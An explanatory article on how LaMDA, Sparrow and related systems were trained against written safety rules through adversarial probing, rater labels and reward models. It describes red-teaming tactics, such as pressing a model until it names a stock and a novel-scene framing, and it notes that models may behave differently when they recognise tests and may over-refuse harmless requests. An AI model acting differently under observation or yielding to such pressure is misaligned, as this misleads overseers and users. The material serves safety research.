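# Written safety rules and adversarial testing in the training of dialogue models

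## What it means to train a chatbot on written rules

A chatbot is a language model trained to hold conversations. To keep it from giving harmful replies, some developers write a list of short rules, such as bans on medical advice or insults, and ask people to try to make the model break them. Raters judge the conversations rule by rule, and the developer uses their judgements to train the model. The two best-documented cases, both from 2022, are LaMDA, a family of dialogue models from Google, and Sparrow, a research chatbot from Google's sister company DeepMind.

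Training uses a finite list of rules and a finite set of labelled conversations, but users of the released chatbot can type anything. The main open question about the method is how far the training carries over to cases that the rules and conversations don't cover. This question has several parts, which can have different answers.

### From language model to chatbot

A *pre-trained language model* is a large neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that they pre-trained their model on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. At this stage, a model continues the text it is given rather than answering a user. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pre-trained Meta model prompted with "The president of the united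 states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to state governors, executive orders and calendar facts. Web text contains both safe and unsafe passages, as Thoppilan and colleagues note, and a model trained to predict that text will produce both. It will also recommend shares, because many people on the web do.

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of example conversations with good replies. The model learns the question-and-answer format and the general style of the examples. Because the examples contain only good replies, this step doesn't show the model which replies to avoid.

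A *classifier* is a model that takes a text and returns the probability that the text belongs to some category. A spam filter is a familiar example. Developers train classifiers on examples that people have labelled.

A *reward model* returns a single number for how good a reply is. The usual kind learns from pairs: a rater sees two replies to one prompt and picks the better, and the developer adjusts the model until its scores predict such picks. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of replies A and B, the standard formula is

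P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A *preference reward model* learns to predict raters' choices by scoring replies. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73% that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring reply. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The model can therefore rank replies, but its scores have no built-in point below which a reply is unacceptable, which is an important limitation when a developer wants to forbid something.

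*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the chatbot generates replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model saves labour by standing in for people who would otherwise have to score every attempt. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training goes wrong when it optimises the reward too hard, which is why developers also limit how far training moves the chatbot from its starting point.

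### One rule, followed through

Sparrow's rules include "Do not offer financial advice". *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper that introduced Sparrow, adds an exception for general questions about investing. LaMDA has a similar rule covering investments, taxes, retirement planning, loans, banking and insurance. The conversation below is invented, but the steps follow Sparrow's design.

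A participant is given the rule and asked to get the model to break it in conversation. This is called *adversarial probing*. The participant starts gently by asking what an index fund is, and the model explains, which the exception allows. The participant then mentions having 5,000 dollars in savings and asks for the one stock to buy before Christmas. The model declines. The participant presses, saying that no one will hold the model to its answer and that a single name is enough. This time the model names a company and suggests buying half now and half after the next earnings report.

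A rater now reads the dialogue alongside the text of the rule and judges whether the model broke it. Sparrow's raters used a five-point scale, which the developers then reduced to two values, break or follow. The resulting *violation label* applies to this specific pair of dialogue and rule. The same dialogue would get "follow" under a rule against insults. If the participant had stopped after the index fund, the label under the financial rule would also be "follow".

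Such near misses are as useful as the violations, because the boundary of the rule lies between them. Whoever wrote the rule may have known clearly what counts as advice, but that idea affects training only through the rule's wording and the raters' judgments. If most raters accept "many people in your position buy bonds", the rule permits it in practice.

Next, developers use the label to train a *rule reward model*. This is a classifier whose input is the dialogue, the text of one rule, and a yes/no question about whether the dialogue model broke that rule. If the classifier gives the stock-tip dialogue a 30% probability of violation and the label is "break", the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.3, about 1.2. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce that penalty, which falls to about 0.1 at a probability of 90%. The classifier uses the same parameters for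 every dialogue and rule, so a correction for one stock tip also changes its estimates for conversations that no one has labelled. Any generalisation to those conversations comes from these changes, and so do the mistakes.

Sparrow's developers used the labels in three ways. The simplest is *reranking*, in which the chatbot drafts several answers to the request for a stock tip, the reward models score them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, perhaps a reply that explains diversification and names no company. This leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Developers can also use the labels to select conversations for supervised fine-tuning, so that the chatbot learns to imitate replies that followed the rules. Finally, the rule reward model can supply part of the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the chatbot itself less likely to produce the tip. DeepMind's *Building safer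 dialogue agents* (2022) describes two reward models at this stage, one trained on participants' preferences and the other on the rule-breaking conversations. Participants then test the retrained chatbot, looking for new ways to make it break the rules.

A language model can take the place of the human rater. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model compares two replies using a written principle, and its choices replace the human ones. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while a model's labels are consistent but biased. A model that misapplies a financial-advice rule's exception for general questions would therefore be likely to do so throughout the data.

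### What separates a rule from its neighbours

Here, a *rule* is a short statement in ordinary language of what a reply must or must not do. Developers also train on three other kinds of standard, and the four are easy to confuse.

A preference only ranks one reply against another. Suppose two replies to the request for a stock name the same company, one with great confidence and the other with a warning about risk. Both break the rule, but most raters would presumably pick the one with the warning, and the preference reward model would learn to score it higher. Preferences also combine every reason a rater might have, including tone, length and usefulness, and a user who asked for a tip may well prefer getting one to a polite refusal. A violation label records only whether a reply breaks a particular rule, regardless of how it compares with other replies.

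A safe/unsafe label is also absolute, but it doesn't record which rule a response broke. LaMDA's developers asked raters about each of their rules (called "safety objectives"), then merged the answers. A response got a safety score of 1 only if at least two of three raters found no violation on every objective, and 0 otherwise. A classifier trained on the merged score learns the same label for a stock tip as for a racial slur. It can't detect financial advice separately, so a bank that wanted its own chatbot to discuss mortgages couldn't turn off just the financial advice rule.

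Developers also write broad principles, which they now tend to set out in a *model specification*, a long document on how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's own version its "formal framework for model behavior". One commitment in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is that people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". A principle like that covers situations its writers never thought of, but someone has to work out what it requires in each of them. If a user with a large credit-card debt asks whether to buy shares, a principle of serving the user's interests might favour telling them to pay off the debt first, but the financial-advice rule, read literally, forbids that answer.

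The line between rules and principles is not sharp. LaMDA's specific bans are grouped under broad headings, such as avoiding results that "create risks of harm". Lambert reproduces a scoring sheet for a museum-exhibit task in which every item is tagged "Hard Rule" or "Principle". Listing exactly five artefacts is a hard rule and clear organisation is a principle, but conveying "a sense of intrigue" is also a hard rule. The tags there mark an item's priority rather than how easily two raters would agree on it. For training on violation labels, agreement is probably more important, because raters who apply a rule differently produce contradictory labels.

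### Four questions inside "does it generalise?"

Suppose that after training, the chatbot no longer gives stock tips to the people who probed it. Someone who asks whether the training generalises could mean any of four things.

They could be asking about *new prompts under the same rule*. For example, the training conversations were about shares, and a new user asks, in an ordinary way, whether to move a pension into gold. Only the topic has changed, since the rule and the manner of asking are the same. LaMDA's safety test is roughly of this type, because its developers set aside the 1,458 dialogue turns as a sample from the same adversarial conversations that supplied training data.

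One possible meaning is *new styles of attack under the same rule*. The participants in training pleaded and insisted. A new user instead asks for a scene from a novel in which a broker tells a client which three real companies to buy this week, and why. The user is seeking the same forbidden content in a form the participants never tried.

To test a model on a *held-out rule*, the developer removes the financial-advice rule and all its labels, trains on the remaining rules, and brings the missing one back only for the test. In one version, the rule reward model receives the rule's text along with the stock-tip dialogue and has to recognise the violation. In another, the chatbot receives the text and has to obey it. Both versions depend on *rule-conditioned tuning*, in which the text of a rule is part of the training input, because otherwise the model has had no practice in using such text.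 The test's difficulty depends on which rules remain. Sparrow's raters also judged legal advice, and a model that has learned to spot a legal recommendation has already learned much of what it needs to spot a financial one. The test would be much harder if only a rule against insults remained.

Finally, *unlisted harms* are harmful replies that break none of the written rules. Suppose a user has lost most of their savings in a week of trading and wants to win it back tonight. The chatbot praises the user's nerve and remarks that winners are the people who don't quit. The reply contains no financial advice, insult or false claim about the world, but it could still help to ruin someone. Thoppilan and colleagues write that no list can cover every safety consideration, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* concedes the same about specific rules.

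Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the next, because each removes something the model may have relied on. A chatbot that had learned to refuse when "invest" or "shares" appears near "should I" would probably handle the pension question but fail on the novel. One that recognised a stock tip in any disguise might have learned this from thousands of labelled tips, which would be little evidence that it could follow a rule for which it had seen no labels. For an unlisted harm, the model does not even have the text of a rule. Passing a later test does not guarantee passing the earlier ones either. A chatbot could respond well to the desperate trader because its fine-tuning data included examples of kindness, and still fail on the novel.

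All four tests also need harmless questions that resemble the forbidden ones. A chatbot that refuses to discuss money at all will never break the financial-advice rule, but it will also refuse to explain what a bond is. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one is called *over-refusal*.

### What different studies can establish

Developers' own records, such as papers and model specifications, establish which rules existed and how people applied them, but not whether the rules changed the model's behaviour. Testing that requires measuring behaviour before and after a training run. But a run usually changes several things together, so a drop in stock tips might be due as much to the extra training conversations as to the rule. A controlled comparison isolates one change by training two models that differ only in that respect, such as one trained with separate rules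 and one with a single general instruction to avoid harm. The result strictly holds only for models and data like those in the experiment.

Held-out tests are the most direct evidence on generalisation if the researchers know what the training contained. Each test covers only the gap between training and test that its designers chose, so a test on pensions does not show how a model would handle novels. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the second *International AI Safety Report*, that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A refusal in a test is weaker evidence if the model might have behaved differently with a customer.

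Observing released systems avoids that problem because the users and their requests are real. But outsiders usually don't have the training data. When a commercial chatbot turns down the request for a broker's monologue, they can't tell whether it has generalised from a rule, whether its developer trained it on that specific trick, or whether a separate filter blocked the reply.

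## How the rules of LaMDA and Sparrow were written

The developers of LaMDA and Sparrow say they based nearly all of their rules on company principles, published lists of risks and expert advice. They then asked people to make the model break those rules. Only four of Sparrow's rules came from watching a model fail.

Developers who write rules in response to failures can cover only failures that somebody has already seen. Writing rules in advance lets them forbid things the model has never done, but they have to guess which of those things are worth forbidding.

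### LaMDA: from company principles to 22 bans

LaMDA's rules are based on Google's AI Principles, the company's published statement of how it intends to develop AI. Thoppilan and colleagues took two aims from it, preventing accidental harm and avoiding introducing or strengthening unfair bias. A research team from different disciplines and cultures then defined safety for a dialogue system and wrote rules that LaMDA's replies should never violate.

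The finished list has 22 entries under three headings. Ten concern risks of harm and ban, for example, explicit instructions for harmful activities, health and safety claims, and personal information that could help an identity thief. One entry forbids promoting regulated goods and services, from alcohol and gambling to fireworks and unapproved supplements. Eight concern unjust impacts on people, such as comparing a group to animals or insects, or calling for its subjugation. The last four concern misinformation. They rule out conspiracy theories that deny a well-documented violent event, and anything a reader could take as a position for or against a political party.

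LaMDA's developers write that their safety work "begins with defining the safety objectives". The people who held adversarial conversations with LaMDA received definitions of harmful, biased and misinformative replies, so they knew what to look for. The instructions also counted "otherwise undesirable" replies as unsafe, and the form for reporting a bad reply had an "Other" option with space for an explanation, so testers could flag harms that weren't on the list. Thoppilan and colleagues describe no step that turned such reports into new rules. They did study replies with low safety scores, but used them to improve their methods.

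*LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* prints its list of safety rules "for illustrative purposes" and says later work will probably change it. It names LaMDA's potential to exploit users' trust or manipulate them, and malicious uses of the model, as topics for future research. It also says its approach misses harms that build up slowly, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot.

The objectives are also limited geographically, because the developers wrote them for a US context and everyone who conversed with LaMDA for the dataset was in the US. The protected characteristics in the list include veteran status, a category familiar from US employment law, though they also include caste. Thoppilan and colleagues add that no single set of objectives can accommodate divergent cultural norms. Their method could encode another society's norms, but that would require a new list and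 new labels.

### Sparrow: 23 rules, mostly from the literature

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* lists all of Sparrow's rules and the sources the developers consulted for them.

| Group | Number of rules | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | No microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias against a marginalised group) | A 2021 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues; a 2019 study of microaggressions |
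| Hate and harassment | 5 | "Do not make statements which are threatening." | The Weidinger taxonomy; a 2020 taxonomy of harmful language online |
| Posing as human | 4 | "Do not build a relationship to the user." | The Weidinger taxonomy |
| Misinformation and advice | 7 | "Do not endorse conspiracy theories" | The Weidinger taxonomy; an in-house legal expert for medical, legal and financial advice; Wikipedia for conspiracy theories |
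| General harm | 1 | A ban on any statement that could be considered harmful | Added for an experiment comparing general and specific rules |
| Helpfulness | 4 | "The agent should not repeat itself unnecessarily." | Observed failures of the baseline model |

The baseline was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, with a hand-written prompt that showed it a well-behaved conversation. It produced harmful language "only infrequently or under adversarial behaviour by users", so the developers had few failures to work from. They therefore looked up possible failures in the literature and wrote rules against them, "instead of writing rules based on example failures", and then looked for cases where the model broke the rules. But the baseline often broke the helpfulness rules without provocation, and four of those rules describe common faults the developers had noticed.

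This explanation fits the rules against threats and slurs better than it fits some of the others. The developers say that the baseline also frequently broke the correctness rules, which came from the literature too. Their example is the rule against claiming to have a body, which their own list classes as a harm rule. In the dialogues collected to train the rule reward model, raters found a violation in 41% of the ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, more than for any other rule. Most of those dialogues came from people trying to provoke violations, so the figure doesn't show how often the model claimed feelings unprompted. But it suggests that a published taxonomy can predict common failures as well as rare ones.

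Sparrow's developers wrote its rules before most of the model's recorded failures, but they drew on literature that was partly a record of other failures. A 2020 taxonomy, for instance, classifies harmful language that already existed online. The developers were therefore using other people's experience rather than imagining harms from scratch.

Sparrow's developers omitted doxing, the publication of someone's private details, even though the 2020 taxonomy includes it, because they couldn't see how to formulate it as a rule. They also left out social and environmental justice, which they thought needed other remedies. They noticed that Sparrow often copied text word for word from the web pages it cited, a fault that none of their rules covered, and suggested that further rules could probably reduce this.

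The developers didn't aim for a complete list, and wrote that their rules would need "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's lead authors, called Sparrow a proof of concept that was not ready for release, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*.

### Why Sparrow's rules are short

One entry in LaMDA's list covers promoting violence, belittling the victims of a tragedy, denying an atrocity and being insensitive about a natural disaster. A rater who reports a violation might mean any of these. Sparrow's developers avoided entries of this kind, and they also wanted to avoid umbrella words such as "toxicity", which earlier researchers had found ambiguous.

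The developers also made the rules "short and standalone" because of how they collected data. Within a single task, a participant dealt with a different rule for each dialogue, and had to understand it quickly without reading the others. Standalone rules suit the rule reward model too, because its input contains the text of only one rule at a time and would lack any definition given elsewhere in the list.

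Splitting a broad standard into small rules creates more work, because someone has to check each rule. The developers thought a person could keep only a handful of rules in mind, and asked their raters to consider at most five at once. They expected the reward model to need a new design before it could handle hundreds or thousands of rules.

Even short rules require judgement. One forbids language that "can reasonably be considered harassment", and another covers views "commonly considered to be conspiracy theories". The rules on medical and legal advice are more concrete. Under these, the model may answer general questions, but it should suggest asking a doctor or a lawyer instead of advising the user itself.

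### Methods that start from failures

Other developers have relied more on failures to decide what to train on. PALMS, from OpenAI, is an early but partial example. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) first chose eight sensitive categories, such as health, relationships and terrorism, then wrote a position on each, with reasons. Their position on health was that the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment, partly because California law restricts medical practice to licensed people.

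Solaiman and Dennison next wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history and technology, and the other ten targeted categories where the model had done badly at first. One of the ten was "What makes a person beautiful?". A professional writer wrote answers that followed the positions, in this case explaining that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations. Solaiman and Dennison then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on the 80 question-and-answer pairs, tested the result and improved the dataset once. They used the model's failures to choose extra examples, but their procedure would also allow developers to revise the positions.

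The results were good for such a small dataset. Human raters scored how well answers to new questions agreed with the positions, on a scale of 1 to 5. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher than the originals in all eight categories, and the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, improved most. To check whether any well-written text would have had the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Those copies became somewhat less toxic, but improved less than the models trained on the positions.

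Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training data, so the training carried over to new topics. But the test questions came from the same eight categories, and the raters judged answers to single questions, where no one pressed the model to change its answer. Some stereotypes also remained after training on the positions. When the researchers had the models complete sentences about Jewish people, the most common descriptive words from the original models included slurs, while those from the fine-tuned models included "Intelligence", which is still a generalisation about a group.

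Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) went further in *IterAlign* and derived the principles themselves from a model's failures. They give provocative prompts to the model they want to improve, and a second model, GPT-3.5, picks out the bad replies. A stronger model, GPT-4, uses those replies to write principles that would prevent similar ones. The original model then revises its replies with these principles in its prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it on the revisions. They repeat the cycle with new prompts, and fine-tune again whenever GPT-3.5 finds more bad replies.

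The early principles for Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, were broad. One was not to encourage "any form of violence, harm, or cruelty towards others". By round 78, GPT-4 was writing principles such as "Ensure accuracy in mathematical calculations". Chen and colleagues see this shift from general problems to specific gaps as the intended pattern. The process sometimes went wrong. One "principle" for a larger version of Vicuna begins with the remark that a message is neutral because it is an internal thought. That is a comment on a particular conversation, and it's hard to see how a model could follow it as a rule.

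Chen and colleagues measured the effect with a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the better of two ready-made answers. Vicuna-7B's score on the harmlessness questions rose from 79% to 93%. The 13-billion-parameter version rose from 79% to 81%, a difference of about one question. Llama-2-13b-chat, a Meta model already trained with RLHF, started at 91% and did not improve. The researchers ran no significance tests and did not repeat the training runs.

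*IterAlign* also claims that its method raised Meta's plain Llama-2-7b to an overall score of 81.4%, above the 78.3% of the version Meta had trained with RLHF. The 81.4% looks like a mistake. The category scores beside it are 66%, 69%, 64% and 81%, and the last category is the smallest, so the overall score should be about 69%. Llama-2-7b's best credible result is 73.8%, which is below the score of Meta's RLHF version. *IterAlign* is therefore decent evidence that principles derived from failures can help a weakly trained model, but not that they can replace RLHF.

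People can also write rules in response to failures. For *ShieldLM* (2024), a project to build a detector of unsafe replies, annotators read various models' replies to provocative questions and marked each one as safe, unsafe or controversial. For each controversial reply, they had to write two rules, a strict one that would make it unsafe and a loose one that would make it safe. The detector takes such rules as input, so its users can choose their own standard.

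More recent methods automate the revision of rules. In *MAC* (2026), one AI agent analyses errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and other agents draft the change. The researchers tested this method on the task of finding personal data in text, and put the rules in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. *SecureCAI* (2026) describes an assistant for cybersecurity staff. Each successful attack produces a report that lists the input, the reply, the type of attack and the principles that the reply violated. These reports are used to revise the principles.

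*AutoSpec* (2026) deals with agents, meaning models that take actions such as running commands on a computer. Experts write the first rules, and the system then revises them using actions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The argument for revising the rules is that hand-written ones stay fixed while the agent gains new tools and its developers update the model, so strict rules block legitimate work and loose ones miss new dangers.

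### Anticipating harms or fitting known ones

None of these methods starts from failures alone, because recognising a failure requires a standard. They differ in how specific that standard is before testing begins. *IterAlign* prompts GPT-4 for principles that improve helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so its principles spell out a standard that was there from the start. *SecureCAI* defines its attacks as attempts to violate existing principles. If an attacker got the assistant to do something harmful that no principle mentioned, it's unclear whether the system would register a failure.

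Rare harms are the best reason to write specific rules early. Thoppilan and colleagues found that most of their participants could find common problems but not rarer ones. A rule list based only on what those participants found would have missed some of the problems where a single bad reply could do the most damage. For example, a rule against giving instructions for human trafficking is worth having even if no tester has ever obtained them.

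A rule written in anticipation of a harm may give the model few violations to learn from. Sparrow's developers collected 517 ratings for the rule against threats, and 9% of them, or about 47, recorded a violation. The number was small partly because threats were rare and partly because the developers deliberately gathered less data on the more harmful rules to protect participants' well-being.

People also can't anticipate every safety problem. The survey *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) notes that new ones keep arising as people use models in new ways. It recommends finding new hazards and collecting data on them, but warns that collecting and labelling the data is expensive.

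Rules based on failures address problems that have actually occurred, but they may fit the known cases too closely. In *IterAlign*, the two 7-billion-parameter models without RLHF gained most in harmlessness when the provocative prompts came from a set of conversations published by Anthropic. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the set's size and partly to its resemblance to the test questions. To the extent that the resemblance explains the gain, the method may do less well on other kinds of attack.

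It is probably best to do as *AutoSpec* does and write rules against the harms that experts can foresee, then revise them when people find others. How much each step contributes is an open question. LaMDA, Sparrow, PALMS and *IterAlign* used different models, rules and tests, so comparing their results can't show which order works better. Testing that would take two training runs on the same model with the same amount of data, one with rules written in advance and the other with rules derived from failures.

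### Who gets to write the rules

Very few people wrote the standards described here. A research team at Google wrote LaMDA's, and a group of DeepMind researchers who consulted domain experts and a lawyer wrote Sparrow's. Two researchers wrote the positions for PALMS. Sparrow's published sources were partly in-house, since Laura Weidinger, the first author of the taxonomy behind most of its rules, also co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

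*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), an outside critique, argues that the values and life experience of everyone involved in such projects matter, including engineers, writers of training examples and evaluators. It describes LaMDA as a tight feedback loop with a very small set of crowdworkers. The concern about evaluators applies even when the rules have broad support, because evaluators still decide how to interpret them.

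The developers largely accept this criticism. Solaiman and Dennison write that no single entity should have the power to decide how models should behave everywhere. They used US law and international human rights law because this was "the lens the authors felt able to model". They also point out that declining to take a position doesn't solve the problem, since "lack of a position is still a position". Asking more people may not solve it either, because a standard that suits a large group can marginalise minorities within it.

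Sparrow's developers say in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* that a main reason for using rules was to let users and affected groups contribute to them. They left this to future work. Separate rules should make it easier, because developers can change the weight of a disputed rule without collecting all the data again. But the developers warn that their method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones. Its effects therefore depend heavily on who controls the rules and whether the people they affect can see them.

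Having a model write the rules doesn't remove the problem of the rule-writer's bias. Chen and colleagues claim that *IterAlign* avoids the biases of whoever proposes the principles, but GPT-4 proposes them, and it has been through its own developer's safety training. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, also used GPT-4, but had it write the rules in advance. They gave it published safety categories and Anthropic's principles as examples, and from the 400 safety rules it produced they kept the 100 that overlapped least. The resulting list is longer than any written for LaMDA or Sparrow, but it still draws on standards that a few organisations had already set.

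Li and colleagues also automated the choice of which rules to apply. For each pair of replies, their system picks five rules, favouring rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the replies differ most. They trained a reward model on the resulting preferences, and in January 2025 it had the highest safety score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The method ranks replies efficiently, but if both replies break a rule equally badly, the system is less likely to pick that rule, so the violation may not affect the label.

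The people who wrote LaMDA's and Sparrow's rules also wrote the accounts of how they did it, which is a weakness in the evidence. A press report, The Decoder's *Deepmind's new chatbot is more helpful, correct and harmless*, gives the same order of events for Sparrow, but it summarises DeepMind's work and isn't independent evidence. Apart from a few remarks like the one about doxing, the developers don't describe the rules they considered and rejected, or the disagreements they had.

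The developers of LaMDA and Sparrow also don't say how much they had chatted with their models before writing the rules. Sparrow's developers adjusted the baseline's prompt in response to behaviour they saw during evaluation, so they saw it fail at some stage of the project. They also say they targeted the rules about more harmful behaviour later in development. They may have had the full list from the start and put off those rules, or the list may have grown during the project. They didn't publish a dated history of the rules, which would settle the question.

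## Provoking rule violations and labelling them

To train on a rule, developers need conversations in which a model breaks it. Violations can take a long time to occur naturally, so developers ask people to provoke them. This is generally called *red teaming*, which *STAR* (2024), following the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products". Red teaming conducted in conversation is called adversarial probing.

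Researchers at Facebook paid people to do this before LaMDA and Sparrow existed, but their training labels recorded only whether a message was safe.

### Safe or offensive

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to fool a classifier rather than a chatbot. The classifier had been trained to spot offensive comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Workers had to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. A message counted as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Workers could earn up to five points per round, with two tries at each point. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on what they had collected and let the workers attack the new version.

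The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The researchers then moved the task into conversation and collected 3,000 more messages, each continuing a dialogue between two people. The average rose to 2.89, because workers could now write things that were offensive only in context. For example, when one speaker said they loved reading more than cooking, a worker answered "reading the menu doesnt count".

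As a control, Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier, and trained other classifiers on them. In samples of 100 messages, 13% of these ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with none from the first adversarial round. The adversarial messages relied more on negation and figurative language. On test messages from the three adversarial rounds, the classifier trained on ordinary messages had an F1 score of 41.8 out of 100, and the one trained on adversarial messages scored 67.6. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms. This is good evidence that provoked examples contain something ordinary ones lack, but the test messages came from the same procedure as the adversarial training messages, which favoured the classifier trained on adversarial messages.

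*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to chatbots themselves. Workers held 14-turn conversations with a bot and tried to goad it into unsafe replies while talking naturally. After each reply, the worker estimated how much of the population would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or over half. Three other people then checked the labels. The dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

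The bluntest tactic, sending the bots offensive messages, worked best. They replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, but to only 12.9% of safe ones. People also disagreed a good deal about which messages were offensive. In a follow-up task on the same conversations, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Xu and colleagues sorted the human messages by type, such as hate speech or profanity, but trained their safety classifier on only two labels. Both datasets also focus on offensive language, so a polite but reckless stock tip would probably be labelled safe.

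### LaMDA: three raters for every reply

LaMDA's developers collected three kinds of conversation. In natural ones, participants could discuss anything. In sensitive ones, they picked a topic they considered controversial or uncomfortable. In adversarial ones, they tried to provoke an unsafe reply at every turn, following instructions to be "as creatively provocative as possible". LaMDA ran without safety filters during these sessions. Conversations ran for five to ten exchanges, and an adversarial participant who got an unsafe reply early could stop after five.

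If all the data had come from provocation, a model could have learned to treat any mention of religion or drugs as a sign of an unsafe reply. The natural and sensitive conversations help prevent this by supplying harmless replies on similar subjects.

Thoppilan and colleagues collected about 8,000 dialogues, totalling 48,000 turns. Three raters from a separate group then read each of LaMDA's replies in context and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether it violated each rule. The developers had tested several versions of this task on ten people. Four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning had also judged 100 conversations, which gave the developers a reference for checking the raters' work.

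Of 48,348 labelled replies, 41,810 (86%) counted as safe. The other 6,538 included 5,570 cases of harm, 2,560 of bias and 1,260 of misinformation. These cases add up to 9,390, which means that many unsafe replies broke rules under more than one heading. The 14% of replies that were unsafe include some from conversations in which nobody was trying to provoke a violation, so the figure isn't a violation rate in the sense used for Sparrow.

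The threshold for a safe reply, two "no" answers out of three, applied to each rule separately, which can give a strange result. Suppose LaMDA tells a user that a herbal pill cures flu, and that doctors from a certain country hide this because they are corrupt. Each rater notices a different problem:

| Rule | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | "No" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't promote unapproved supplements | yes | no | no | 2 |
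| Don't call a group corrupt | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Don't contradict medical consensus | no | no | yes | 2 |

For every rule, at least two of the three raters found no violation, so the reply counts as safe, even though each rater found a violation of some rule. If the developers had instead counted the raters who found any violation and taken the majority, the same answers would have made the reply unsafe by three votes to none.

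The problem arises only if raters mark the single rule that strikes them most rather than every rule that applies. If three rules fit a reply equally well and three raters each pick one at random, the chance that they all pick different rules is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%. Thoppilan and colleagues say they did not examine patterns of disagreement between raters, so it's unclear how often this happened.

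The "maybe" option can cause a reply to count as unsafe even though no rater was sure that it broke a rule. If one rater answers "no" on a rule and the other two answer "maybe", the rule has only one "no", which is too few for the reply to count as safe.

### Sparrow: one rule per conversation

In the Sparrow study, participants tried to make the model break one rule per conversation. The same participant then rated the model's behaviour against that rule as "definitely break", "probably break", "unsure", "probably follow" or "definitely follow". In a separate task, raters read finished dialogues and judged them against a rule.

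Participants who judge their own attempts know what they were trying to make the model say, so they may recognise a subtle success that a stranger would miss. But they may also want to believe they succeeded.

The developers merged the two "break" answers and the two "follow" answers, and discarded "unsure". Discarding the unsure answers makes the labels cleaner but removes some borderline cases. It also affects the violation rate. If participants judge that Sparrow broke the rule in 8 of 100 conversations and are unsure about 20, the rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, rather than 8%.

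A Sparrow label also covers a whole dialogue, recording whether the model broke the rule at any point, whereas LaMDA's raters judged each reply separately. The rule reward model therefore has to learn from many examples which part of a dialogue broke the rule.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* reports 14,576 dialogues from adversarial probing, and gives the number of ratings for each rule. They add up to 27,522, spread very unevenly:

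| Group of rules | Rules | Ratings | Average per rule | Share of ratings recording a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as human | 4 | 11,904 | 2,976 | 28–41% |
| Misinformation and advice | 7 | 7,564 | 1,081 | 8–27% |
| General harm | 1 | 955 | 955 | 22% |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3,589 | 897 | 23–26% |
| Stereotypes | 2 | 1,061 | 531 | 10–14% |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | 2,449 | 490 | 9–15% |

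The rule against claiming feelings or opinions has the most ratings, 4,302, and the rule against sexual aggression has the fewest, 284. The gap in violations is even larger, because participants also succeeded less often at getting the model to break the more harmful rules. The rule reward model had roughly 1,760 recorded violations of the first rule to learn from and about 37 of the second.

The percentages cover several versions of Sparrow, because the developers kept collecting dialogues as they improved the model. They turned to the rules against more harmful behaviour later, so a low figure for threats could mean that threats are hard to provoke, or that participants were probing a better model by then.

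### Protecting the people who probe

The number of examples for rules about harm was kept small largely on purpose, because people who probe for hate speech have to write provocations and read the model's replies. Sparrow's developers capped the number of examples for each of these rules and how often a participant could be exposed to certain harms. They raised the caps only if participants didn't report that the work was affecting them. Participants could skip any task or rule without penalty.

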